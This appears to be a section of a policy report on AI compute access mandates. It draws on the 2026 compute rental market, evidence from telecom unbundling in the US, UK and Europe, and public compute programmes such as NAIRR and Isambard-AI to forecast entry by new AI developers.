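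The 90-day notice period is a weakness. A four-month training run lasts longer than that, so SpaceX could in principle give notice on the first day of a run and have its chips back before the run finished. A mandate that only guaranteed the length of a lease might help even Anthropic.

Meta is a less clear case. According to Quartz (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2025 that companies were offering to buy its compute for more than it had paid, and in July 2026 Meta was in "very preliminary" talks with Anthropic. Constantin (2026) put the possible deal at $10 billion. But by October, 华尔街见闻 was reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Meta for compute and that Zuckerberg had politely declined.

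Meta may have turned Anthropic down to protect its own laboratory. But Meta was also short of compute. SemiAnalysis found that most of the capacity Meta was adding came from third parties, and a company that is renting chips has reason not to lease them out. Nobody outside Meta can tell which reason mattered. If Meta refuses Anthropic again once it has chips to spare, and leases them to a drug company instead, rivalry will be the better explanation.

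The shortage began to ease in November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, about what its biggest customers were already paying. Small renters had therefore been paying at least 25% more than the biggest customers. If that premium had reflected the extra cost and risk of serving them, it should have outlasted the shortage, but it didn't. By the test set out above, this counts as overcharging. A nondiscrimination duty would have prevented it, but SpaceX would then have had to choose among its customers in some other way, which would probably also have favored large ones with good credit.

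In December, brokers were hearing that AI companies had rented too much compute and wanted to resell it. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) relays a report that one well-known start-up was already reselling compute, even though its main business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. Some of the autumn's shortage apparently came from hoarding, a practice the FTC's documents had described a few years earlier.

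It is still unclear how far the market has turned. Several price indexes show rents holding fairly steady, though McKay notes that they draw mainly on smaller clouds and provide little information about the hyperscalers. Parekh reports that Ornn, one of the same index providers, showed rents for Nvidia's B300 chip down 24% since mid-October. The choice of starting date may explain part of the conflict, because rents for a related chip, the B200, were still 48% higher than in late August. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described companies that still couldn't rent enough capacity to serve their customers.

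### What a frontier training run costs

xAI, then a separate company and now part of SpaceX, said it used a cluster of 200,000 chips to train Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the training cost about half a billion dollars, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

Prices have gone up since. At the reduced rate of $10 to $12 an hour for a Blackwell chip, the start-up's 288 million chip-hours would cost between $2.9 billion and $3.5 billion, four or five times the $720 million calculated from the invented list price. A provider that wanted 30% in advance would ask for roughly $1 billion. Blackwell chips are much faster than the H100, so the start-up would need fewer of them, but the total would still be far more than most young companies could afford.

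A cheaper option is to rent older chips. Parekh reports that Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53. Renting the whole cluster for four months would cost $720 million. It has a quarter as many chips as Grok 4 had, which may be too few to catch the leaders, who have advanced since then. Still, any company with the money could apparently rent a large cluster from an owner that trains its own frontier models, even though no law obliges SpaceX to offer it.

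If lack of compute were the only thing keeping newcomers out, a well-funded developer should take that cluster and train a competitive model on it. If Google or a company that serves existing models takes it instead, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of money or talent. Money may be getting harder to raise as chips get easier to obtain. McKay cites a report that OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round even after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and a start-up with no revenue is unlikely to find fundraising easier.

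The evidence that companies refuse compute to rivals because they are rivals consists of the FTC's one case of priority and perhaps Meta's answer to Anthropic. Shortage and lack of money explain much more of what happened in 2026. But the evidence is skewed, because companies announce leases and keep quiet about rejections. A start-up that a hyperscaler has turned down still hopes to rent from it next year, so it has a reason not to complain publicly. A regulator could settle the question by requiring the large providers to report every request for more than, say, 10,000 chips, along with the price offered, the reply, and who got the chips instead.

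### What happens when a developer loses access

The United States has begun restricting Chinese companies' remote access to compute, which is close to the opposite of an access mandate. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export controls already kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese developers had been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia.

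Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is one of the companies affected. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Moonshot already has the researchers, and its models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Its case is about as close to an experiment as this subject offers, because a government is changing a capable developer's access to compute but not its staff or know-how.

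If the forecast is right, access to compute matters a great deal to a company that is already good at training models. But it is only a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in how people see the rule. Moonshot's release dates in 2027 will be better evidence, provided one allows for any licences the US government grants and any Chinese-made chips the company buys.

The comparison with a mandate has limits. The US rule restricts many suppliers at once, whereas a start-up refused by one American cloud can try another, so a single refusal should do less harm. The harm to a company that knows how to use compute and loses it is also a poor guide to how much a company without that knowledge would gain from getting it. Moonshot's case shows that a frontier developer needs compute, which few people doubted, but not that compute is what a typical newcomer lacks.

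The rule may also make it easier for American start-ups to get a cluster next year, because Chinese start-ups can't get one. According to Parekh, SemiAnalysis expects the rule to send chips from Asia back to the United States, on top of a rise in worldwide shipments of new AI chips from an estimated 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

### Ways to get compute without a mandate

Smaller clouds are the most established alternative to the hyperscalers. CERRE lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and several others that specialise in AI, and reports that Nvidia has given some of them early access to new chips and invested in CoreWeave. Nvidia would rather not depend on a few giant customers, some of which now design their own chips. But the giants rent from the smaller clouds too. Microsoft has rented from CoreWeave, and SemiAnalysis expects Meta to bring a huge amount of business to CoreWeave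 and Nebius. In a shortage, a start-up therefore has to bid against the hyperscalers for capacity at the smaller clouds.

Investors have started to pool computing capacity. In July 2026 Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, set up a GPU cluster reserved for its start-ups, and the investment firm Radical Ventures helps the companies it backs to arrange contracts with suppliers, according to 华尔街见闻. A single buyer acting for fifty start-ups can offer suppliers steadier use and better credit than any of them could alone. This suits small experiments and modest products, but it wouldn't help much with a frontier run, because one company would need the whole pool for months, leaving no capacity for the others.

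Nvidia has a programme that addresses the financing problem directly. According to Quartz, data-centre operators install Nvidia's systems and share their cloud revenue with it, so that AI companies can use large clusters without paying to build them. One of the first two partners, Sharon AI, plans up to 40,000 chips, and the other, Firmus Technologies, plans a campus in Indonesia with up to 170,000. Nvidia says young AI companies often can't obtain financing even when they sign long-term commitments. It has a commercial interest in this account, but it also has every reason to know why potential customers don't buy.

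A campus of 170,000 chips would be large enough for frontier training, but the customers Nvidia has in mind, such as Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, mostly run models for other businesses. Nvidia presents the whole programme as a response to growing demand for inference, so it may not change the start-up's position much.

The US government has proposed a market where people trade compute like wheat or oil. MeriTalk reported that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said large-scale users often have to sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. The plan suggested spot markets, where people buy compute for immediate use, and forward markets, where they agree now on a price for later delivery. People in the industry told MeriTalk at the time that no such market existed. The rental indexes that have appeared since are a step towards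 one, because traders need an agreed price.

Such a market would make hoarding less attractive, since a company could easily sell spare hours and buy more when it needed them. It would also make it harder to refuse a buyer, because sellers on an exchange usually don't choose who buys. But an exchange needs a standard unit, and the natural one is an hour on a given type of chip. Chip-hours from many sellers don't add up to a training cluster, so the start-up would still have to find one owner with enough chips in one building and persuade it to sign a contract.

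## Using telecom unbundling to forecast entry and investment

No government has yet made the owners of AI clusters lease them to rivals, but many have made telephone companies lease out parts of their networks. That policy, called unbundling, produced a large body of evidence on how many companies enter the market and whether companies keep building networks. This evidence is better than any comparable evidence on compute, though telecom companies funded much of it. Some differences between telephone lines and chips also change the forecast.

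### Unbundling in the United States, 1996 to 2005

Before 1996 most Americans could buy local telephone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of that year gave new companies three ways to enter the market. They could build a network and connect it to the incumbent's, buy the incumbent's service at a wholesale discount and resell it, or lease pieces of the incumbent's network and combine them with their own equipment. The most valuable piece was the local loop, the copper wire between a home and the nearest telephone exchange. Entrants could also lease the switches that route calls and the lines that join exchanges, and they could install equipment inside the incumbent's buildings.

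If the two companies couldn't agree on a price, the state regulator set one using a method prescribed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), called total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC). The regulator estimated what it would cost an efficient company to provide the loop today with the best available technology, taking only the locations of the existing exchanges as given. It then added a reasonable profit and a share of overheads. The incumbent's actual spending didn't count, so if a loop had cost $1,500 to install and an efficient company could now do it for $900 (invented figures), the rent was based on the $900. Incumbents objected that the method compared them with a hypothetical, perfectly efficient company.

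The incumbents fought the rules in court for years. In 1997 a federal appeals court struck down the pricing method, TELRIC, holding that prices were a matter for the states. The Supreme Court restored the FCC's authority in 1999 but told it to reconsider which elements incumbents had to lease. The Act required the FCC to consider whether lack of an element would "impair" an entrant, and the Court thought it had barely done so. A compute mandate with a similar test, of whether lack of compute is what keeps developers out, would probably end up in court over it too. The Supreme Court upheld TELRIC in 2002. By then Covad, NorthPoint and Rhythms, three of the best-known companies that leased lines to sell broadband, had all filed for bankruptcy.

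The retreat began with broadband. Under a rule called line sharing, an entrant could lease just the high-frequency part of a loop for DSL (broadband over a telephone line) while the incumbent carried voice calls over the same wire. An appeals court rejected the rule in 2002 because the FCC had ignored competition from cable, and the FCC dropped it in February 2003. After that, an entrant had to lease the whole loop or negotiate a private deal. In March 2004 the same court threw out the core of the remaining leasing rules, and the government chose not to appeal. In June 2005, in Brand X, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's view that cable internet was an "information service", free of a telephone company's duties to serve others. That August the FCC put DSL in the same category.

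The unbundling rules changed about every sixteen months between 1997 and 2005. A business that leased copper lines could just about wait for a ruling because the lines would still be there, but the chips in a cluster would be obsolete by the time an AI developer won the right to lease them after the same wait.

### Late orders and slow lines

A right to lease is of little use if the incumbent delivers late. In late 1999 rivals complained that the New York incumbent, which soon became Verizon, was leaving their orders unfilled. The company paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. A customer of one rival then sued under antitrust law, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2004. The Court held that the duty to help rivals came from the 1996 Act and that antitrust law did not add another. The Vanderbilt bill would avoid that problem by creating its own right to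 sue. But $13 million was not much for a company of Verizon's size to pay to keep customers, and a cloud company might also decide that keeping customers is worth such a payment.

Britain had a similar series of disputes about discrimination by BT, the former state monopoly (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014, *Unbundling the incumbent*). In 2005 BT agreed to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, and the paper reports no claims of discrimination since. But the paper's speed tests from 2009 show that customers of rivals that relied on BT to run their lines had connections about 17% slower than those of BT's own customers. Some people alleged that BT had slowed those lines on purpose. A more mundane explanation is that two companies sharing control of a line coordinate badly.

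A start-up whose cluster is run by a competitor could be treated the same way and find it just as hard to prove intent. The competitor might be slow to replace failed chips, or schedule maintenance at awkward times. Delay would also do more damage than it did in telecoms, because a developer that waits three months for a cluster may release a model that is already out of date.

### Does leasing lead to building?

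Most regulators hoped that entrants would lease for a while and then build their own networks. In 2001 the economist Martin Cave proposed the ladder of investment as a way to achieve this. *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach* (Bourreau, Doğan and Manant, 2010) describes it in detail. An entrant starts on the lowest rung by reselling the incumbent's service, which takes little money. Once it has customers and knows the market, it leases lines and installs its own equipment. At the top it builds a complete network and no longer needs the incumbent.

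The more an entrant earns by leasing, the less it gains by building its own network, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a company would earn 50 a year from its own network, which costs 25 a year to finance. If it has no other way into the market, building brings in a net 25 a year. If it already earns 30 a year by leasing, building means giving up 30 to get 25, so it keeps leasing. Cave's remedy was to raise the rent for each level of access after a time, or to set a date when that access ends. If the rent rises by 10, leasing earns only 20 and the company builds.

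European regulators endorsed the ladder but mostly kept its rungs available. They argued that different regions and business models needed different kinds of access, so entrants could choose among several at once. Bourreau and colleagues think this departs fundamentally from Cave's plan, because an entrant satisfied with one rung has less reason to climb. (France Telecom, an incumbent, funded their research.) In its review of broadband markets, the European regulators' group, ERG (2005), reported that entrants were moving from simple resale to bitstream access, in which the incumbent still runs the line. Use of shared lines and fully leased loops was also growing, and the group concluded that the ladder existed and that entrants were starting to climb it. But even a fully leased loop belongs to the incumbent, so these trends aren't evidence that entrants were building their own networks.

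Bacache-Beauvallet, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014), in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, used European Commission data to test the whole ladder, which they model as three rungs (bitstream, leased loops and entrants' own new networks). They found no support for the step that matters most, from leased loops to new networks. Bourreau and Drouard (2014), in *Progressive entry and the incentives to invest in alternative infrastructures*, offer a possible reason. In their model, the experience an entrant gains while leasing speeds up its investment unless the prospects for building are good. In that case the experience delays investment, so leasing holds back the companies that were most likely to build anyway.

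AI developers already climb something like a ladder of investment without a regulator, first renting chips by the hour, then reserving clusters, then taking whole data centres. Anthropic's plan to lease sites that partners run on its behalf is near the top. The inference start-ups that bought their own chips in November 2026 did so because they couldn't rent enough. This fits Cave's argument that tenants build when leases become expensive or scarce. A mandate that offered cheap, guaranteed leases with no end date would remove some of the pressure to build.

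### Who entered in Britain

Nardotto and colleagues have the best evidence on entry because they could observe it at each exchange. Ofcom, the British regulator, gave them quarterly subscriber counts for all 5,587 of BT's exchanges from December 2005 to December 2009. To unbundle an exchange, an entrant had to install equipment there at a cost of about £100,000, which it couldn't recover if it left. Entrants had unbundled 12% of exchanges at the start of the period and 36% at the end. They chose the large exchanges, so by 2009 at least one entrant could serve about 85% of British telephone lines.

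Early entry rates would have been a poor guide to later ones. In 2005, an exchange needed about 29,000 lines to attract one entrant and 111,000 to attract three. By the end of 2009, the figures were 11,000 and 29,000. Demand had grown and equipment had probably become cheaper, so entry that was unprofitable in the first year was profitable in the fourth. In frontier AI, the threshold for entry seems to be rising instead. Training runs cost more each year, so a developer that could afford to enter in 2025 might not be able to in 2028, even on the same regulated terms.

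The entrants' share of broadband subscribers rose from 2% to 38%. Over the same period, the share on lines that BT ran but other companies sold under their own brands fell from 41% to 15%, while BT's own retail share stayed at about a quarter. Much of the entrants' growth therefore came from existing competitors taking control of lines that BT had been running for them. The main entrants were Sky, a satellite broadcaster, the mobile operators O2 and Orange, and TalkTalk, a telephone company. All of them had customers before they leased any loops. If compute goes the same way, the first companies to claim mandated clusters will be established developers, and perhaps large firms from neighbouring industries, rather than start-ups that want 100,000 chips.

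Nardotto and colleagues compared each exchange with its own past, allowing for the national trend, and found that entry through unbundling reduced broadband take-up by about 1 percentage point on average. Entry raised take-up by about 2.5 points at first, but this effect shrank by roughly 0.4 points a quarter, so the gain had gone after about a year and a half. Take-up was about 2 points higher at exchanges with entrants than at those without, but entrants chose places where take-up would have been high anyway.

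As a check, they used the size of each exchange and its distance from the main network to predict where entrants would go. With that method, entry still added 1.7 points in late 2007 but subtracted 4.2 by late 2009. The two methods give different dates for when the benefit ran out, but both suggest that unbundling brought broadband to people sooner without bringing it to more of them in the end. Competition from cable, which had its own wires, added about 2 points throughout.

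Quality improved more clearly. In about a million speed tests from 2009, lines on which entrants had installed their own equipment were about 19% faster than BT's own lines and 43% faster than the lines BT ran for rivals (bitstream). O2's lines were 66% faster than BT's. Entrants could improve the service only when they controlled the equipment. This is good evidence for defining a compute product as a cluster on which the customer can run any software, rather than as a managed service, which would be the equivalent of bitstream.

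BT did not offer faster lines in places where it faced entrants. But it sold the same packages across the country, so any reaction to entrants would have been national, and a comparison between exchanges couldn't detect it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that incumbents ignore competitors they are forced to help, which would have been reassuring about racing.

The research had support from a university chair that Orange finances. Orange leased lines from the incumbent in Britain and was itself the incumbent in France, so it is hard to say which result it would have preferred.

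### Whether owners stopped investing

The best-known evidence that unbundling discouraged infrastructure investment comes from Grajek and Röller's *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012). They collected the accounts of more than 70 telephone companies in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006 and measured infrastructure by the value of land, buildings and equipment. They scored access regulation in each country and year from 0 to 1, by how many of five rules were in force. Four rules gave entrants different kinds of access to the incumbent's lines, and the fifth made the incumbent keep separate accounts for its network.

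Regulation and investment influence each other, so a simple correlation could mislead. For example, a regulator may open up a network because the incumbent has just invested in it. Grajek and Röller therefore predicted each country's regulation partly from its neighbours' rules and its government's politics, which shouldn't affect telephone investment directly. They found that a half-point rise in the index, roughly the change in western Europe between 1997 and 2002, reduced incumbents' infrastructure and increased entrants' combined infrastructure. There were more entrants, but they relied more on the incumbent's network, and each seems to have invested less.

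Grajek and Röller put the net loss at €16.4 billion, almost 23% of the infrastructure stock. Their model uses logarithms, and they read changes in a logarithm as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. They report a long-run fall of 47% for incumbents and a rise of 96% for entrants, but a change of −0.47 in a logarithm is a fall of about 37%, and a change of +0.96 is a rise of about 160%. With those percentages and the same averages, the net loss is a little over €3 billion. The result is still a loss, but most of the €16.4 billion that a legislator might quote comes from the approximation.

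There are other reasons for caution. The main estimates rest on 110 observations, and without the correction for two-way influence, the effect of regulation on investment is not statistically significant. Grajek and Röller disclosed in seminar slides that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent, initiated and supported the work. On the other hand, European regulators mostly let incumbents earn a reasonable return on their capital, which is gentler than TELRIC, so the harshest form of pricing doesn't explain the result.

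The finding about regulators may be more useful for compute than the one about money. When an incumbent built more, its regulator tended to respond by making access easier. An owner that expects this will build less, whatever the current rules are. A compute mandate that starts at 5% of capacity could have the same effect if owners expect regulators to demand 20% once a cluster succeeds.

Milder duties may do less harm to investment. Net neutrality, which forbids internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic, resembles a nondiscrimination duty more than a duty to lease at cost, because the owner keeps control of its network and basic prices. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024) cites figures from the campaign group Free Press, which show American broadband companies' capital spending rising while net neutrality was in force and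 falling after its repeal. The article's author, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 rules, concedes that many things affect total spending. Still, Verizon's finance chief told investors in 2014 that the coming rules would not influence how the company invested.

### What happened when America stopped

Hazlett and Caliskan (2008), in *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation*, found that American DSL growth sped up after the FCC dropped line sharing in 2003. If forced sharing had helped broadband, growth should have slowed. At the end of 2002, cable companies, which had never had to share their networks, served 11.3 million broadband customers, against 5.5 million DSL lines. By the end of 2006, DSL had about 65% more subscribers than it would have had on its earlier trend, or eight to ten million extra households. To rule out a general boom, the study compared American DSL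 with American cable and with both cable and DSL in Canada. The Consumer Federation of America had wrongly predicted that the FCC's decision would choke off growth.

The 65% estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect because it relies on extending a straight line from the early years. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, so subscriptions would have risen above that line under almost any policy. The increase in subscribers also doesn't show an increase in competitors, since the change made leasing more expensive for entrants and the incumbents could have added all of those households themselves.

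Cable may explain much of the difference between the American and British results. It reached nearly every American home but only about half of British ones, and in Britain unbundling increased broadband take-up less in areas with cable than in areas without it. Where customers already have a second network, forced sharing helps less, and any loss of investment is more likely to outweigh the gain. Compute is closer to the American case because a developer can choose among several owners, even if a few hold most of the chips.

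The FCC later asked Harvard's Berkman Center to review broadband policy around the world, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations funded the work. According to Broadband Breakfast, the October 2009 draft concluded that open access policies were "almost universally understood as having played a core role" in most of the high-performing countries. In comments to the FCC, the economist Thomas Lenard (2009) objected that the draft was incomplete, was not objective, and ignored important research by prominent scholars. He urged the agency to give it little if any weight.

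The final version, the Berkman Center's *Next Generation Connectivity* (2010), added a long review of that research and judged the statistical work to be sparse, often weak and heavily influenced by industry funding. It put more trust in case studies, which favoured open access. The complaint about funding is fair, given who sponsored the studies above. But case studies can't easily isolate the effect of leasing rules, because Japan and the Nordic countries differ from the United States in many other ways. The Berkman Center also denied wanting to bring back the American rules of the 1990s, and described voluntary sharing arrangements in the Netherlands and Switzerland as alternatives.

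### The option-value objection

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a cluster that costs 100. The cluster will return 180 if demand is strong and 40 if demand is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average return is 110, so the company expects to gain 10 and builds the cluster.

Now suppose a mandate lets rivals wait to see how demand turns out before deciding whether to take half the cluster at cost. When demand is strong, they pay 50 for half the cluster and the owner earns 90 from the other half, so its profit is 40 instead of 80. When demand is weak, they take none of it and the owner loses 60, as before. On average the owner now loses 10, so it doesn't build the cluster.

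Economists say such a rule gives rivals a free option, a right to buy that they use only when it is profitable. Grajek and Röller trace the argument to work by Jerry Hausman, Robert Pindyck and others on telephone networks. The usual reply is that the price can include a risk premium. In this example, the owner breaks even if rivals pay 70 for their half instead of 50. At 90, rivals gain nothing because they pay the full amount their half is worth to them. At any price in between, both the owner and the rivals expect to gain. Rivals could also share any losses by committing to lease before demand is known.

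| Arrangement | Owner's profit if demand is strong | If demand is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 80 | −60 | 10 |
| Rivals may take half for 50 after seeing demand | 40 | −60 | −10 |
| Rivals may take half for 80 after seeing demand | 70 | −60 | 5 |
| Rivals commit to half for 50 in advance | 40 | −30 | 5 |

The reply is correct, but it requires the regulator to forecast demand accurately. If the chance of strong demand were 60% instead of 50%, the break-even price would fall from 70 to 50, and selling at cost would be enough. A regulator that estimated 60% when the true chance was 50% would set a price that it thought was fair but that was too low for the cluster to be built. Nobody in the AI industry can estimate that chance to within ten percentage points. In the spring of 2026, small companies were accepting almost any terms to get chips, but by December some start-ups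 had rented too many and wanted to resell them.

Commitment in advance requires less forecasting, and the market already uses it through multi-year contracts and upfront payments. But start-ups find these terms the hardest to meet. A mandate that waived these terms for start-ups would give them the free option, while one that kept the terms would mainly help companies that can already get a lease. The Vanderbilt bill's ban on discounts for committed spending would make matters worse by removing customers' reward for sharing the risk.

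### How chips differ from telephone lines

Abecassis, Ryder and colleagues (2024) argue in *The European telecoms regulatory framework* that telecom rules don't suit the cloud. Amazon Web Services commissioned their report from the consultancy Analysys Mason. They point out that European telecom regulation grew out of state monopolies and that people gain directly from joining the telephone network everyone else uses, whereas the cloud is young, sells mostly to businesses and has many providers competing in different ways. They expect that extending telecom rules to the cloud would raise costs and weaken incentives to invest in Europe.

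Amazon had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the report deals with a proposal to bring cloud services generally under Europe's telecom code, not with leasing clusters. Its "many providers" may also include few that can offer 100,000 chips in one place. But its point about history is a good one. BT belonged to the state until 1984, and its copper was in the ground long before anyone asked it to share, so an access rule could not have stopped it from building that network. Most of the compute that developers will use in 2029 doesn't exist yet, and an owner that dislikes the terms of a mandate can order fewer chips. The effect on investment is therefore likely to matter more for chips than it did for copper.

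A local line was also very expensive to duplicate. Virgin Media, Britain's cable company, had not extended its network since the 1990s because digging up more streets cost too much. But a company with enough money and electricity can build its own compute cluster, as SpaceX and CoreWeave have done. So compute lacks the permanent bottleneck that was the best argument for unbundling. Its bottlenecks recur when chips or power run short for a year or two. A permanent access duty is poorly suited to these temporary shortages, especially if it discourages the building that would end them.

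Mandated access to compute can displace other customers. When a British household moved from BT to Sky, its line moved with it, and no other household lost one. Line sharing even let two companies use the same wire. A training cluster can't be shared this way, so if a start-up gets 100,000 chips for four months, another developer has to wait. A forecast of entry therefore has to subtract whatever the displaced customers would have done with those chips. In telecoms, the number of new entrants was a reasonable measure of what leasing had added. In a compute shortage, that number could rise while the total amount of frontier training stayed the same.

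TELRIC is also awkward to apply to compute because chips lose their value within years, while copper lasts for decades. Suppose a cluster costs 90 and lasts three years, and the regulator ignores interest and sets the first year's rent at 30. If new chips can do the same work for a third less each year, the rent falls to 20 in the second year and about 13 in the third, so the owner recovers only 63 of its 90. With rents falling at that rate, the owner would have to charge about 43 in the first year to break even, which is when the start-up most wants the chips. A regulator could allow for this, but it would have to guess how fast the next generation would improve. In a shortage, even a correct cost-based rent would be well below the market price, so the queue for chips would grow.

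Rapid improvement in chips might also work in a mandate's favour. *Unbundling the Incumbent and Deployment of High-Speed Internet* (Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi, 2019) models competition on an old copper network before studying more than 36,000 French municipalities. In the model, more competitors on the old network encourage investment in a faster one if the new technology is good enough, and discourage it otherwise. New AI chips are usually much better than old ones, so a duty that covered only chips past a certain age might push owners to buy the next generation sooner, to escape competition from firms renting the older chips. A start-up would get a usable cluster more cheaply, though probably not one good enough to catch the leaders.

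The biggest difference for entry is the size of the first investment. Sky or O2 could spend £100,000 on one exchange and see how it went before moving to the next. The start-up must begin with a $720 million lease, and it has no second market to try if the model disappoints. British entry rates should therefore apply reasonably well to companies that run existing models for customers, since they can begin with a few hundred chips and add more, but the rates are much too optimistic for frontier training. Judging by the telecom record, a well-drafted mandate would probably bring in dozens of companies that run existing models within a few years. It might bring in one new frontier developer, but it seems more likely to bring in none.

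## Using public compute programmes to forecast who would use the capacity

Several governments already give researchers and start-ups AI compute free or well below the market price. Because these programmes also supply AI compute, they are a better guide than telephone networks to who would apply for it under a mandate. Telephone networks are more informative about how hyperscalers would behave, since a government lending its own machine has no competing model to protect. The programmes are most useful for showing what officials do when they have a fixed number of chips and far more applicants than they can serve.

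### What each programme offers

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives users free access to university and government machines and to resources donated by companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and NSF reports that it also served 6,000 students.

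NAIRR has never had many chips. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's CSET, put its original capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Nearly nine-tenths of that was Summit, an old supercomputer due to retire in October 2024. In January, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed systems that together have 1,360 H100-generation chips and a larger number of older ones. Other federal programmes use some of the same machines. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, but that pays for coordination, a web portal and user support rather than a new cluster.

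Companies' donations to NAIRR are modest and can stop. According to NSF, Voltage Park, a small cloud company, promised the whole programme a million H100 hours, worth about $2 million at recent rental prices. Dahan and colleagues list the cloud contributions from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause", as they also were the previous September. A mandate would at least stop providers from pausing their contributions when chips became scarce.

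The UK's AI Research Resource has more modern chips. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each roughly equal to an H100 for training, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Access is free, and grants run from 10,000 chip-hours for beginners to a million for favoured start-ups.

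The European Union funds a network of AI Factories, supercomputing centres that also help companies use them. California Compute, a campaign coalition, puts their number at 15 by 2026. It also says the EU's whole supercomputing programme has a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free access. The best-known models trained on these machines are fairly small. EuroLLM-9B, trained in Barcelona for European languages, has nine billion parameters. The EU also plans gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each, the cluster size that the start-up in the earlier example wants. They are to be public-private partnerships, so the private partners will presumably want much of the capacity.

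India charges for compute but subsidises the price, so its programme is the closest of these to a mandate with regulated rates. *Sovereign AI* (2025) gives the IndiaAI Mission's budget as 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) and describes a third tender that added 3,850 GPUs and 1,050 of Google's AI chips. By late 2025 the government was advertising about 38,000 chips at around 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour, less than half the market rent for an H100. The programme's best-known beneficiary is Sarvam, a start-up that trains models on Indian languages. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that health and education services now use Sarvam's models, and that India still depends on foreign capital and chips.

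Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, in Lugano, has more than 10,000 GH200s, about twice as many as Isambard-AI. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train Apertus on it, and released the model in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team published the model's weights, data and methods, and prioritised openness and coverage of many languages over a top ranking.

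CalCompute, California's planned public cluster, has no chips, users or models. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI (LegiScan, *CA SB53*) set up a consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. The legislature had not funded CalCompute by May 2026, according to California Compute.

### Who applies when compute is free

Academic researchers want public compute because they typically have little of their own. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no cloud budget. But making compute free doesn't spread its use evenly across universities. On America's shared national research systems, which are free and open to applicants from any state, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and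 used about three-quarters of the computing time.

Allen and Taufer suggest that this is partly because applying takes time and staff that poorer universities lack. A NAIRR proposal is only three pages long, but applicants must calculate exactly how much compute they need and show that they can start at once. Michael and Middelkoop (2025) warn in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* that reviewers also want "demonstrated experience at similar scales", which a team that has never had a large cluster would struggle to show. Small starter grants help because a team can use one to earn a larger one, but even the largest grants provide far less compute than a frontier training run uses.

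British start-ups have been just as keen. Sovereign AI, the government fund that chooses which of them get compute, reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it had received over 200 applications in three months, for a total of more than 67 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if every chip ran day and night. The fund's list of applicants' projects starts with frontier models and also includes drug discovery and cybersecurity tools.

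Those figures probably overstate what start-ups would lease under a mandate. The average application asked for about 335,000 hours, which would cost $670,000 at $2 an hour, and some founders who applied for that much compute wouldn't pay for it. The British offer isn't entirely free, though, because Sovereign AI gets a right of first refusal on future investment in several of the first six recipients, according to a UK government press release.

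Frontier developers are missing from all these programmes because most of the routes exclude them and the grants are too small to interest them. The record is therefore of little use for forecasting who would use capacity under a duty to serve everybody, since OpenAI or Anthropic could then claim chips too. It is much more useful for forecasting who would use capacity reserved for named groups. For example, Australia's planned duty on hyperscalers names start-ups and researchers among its beneficiaries, and largely the same groups apply for Isambard-AI.

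### What they build

Most recipients use AI for something other than building a general-purpose model. The University of Bristol's stories include a system that monitors 200 dairy cows for signs of illness and an air-pollution model that needed two days on eight chips. A team from Manchester and University College London used 50,000 hours to build over 600 models for financial forecasting. The university chose these cases to promote its machine, so they are probably better than average, but their variety is believable.

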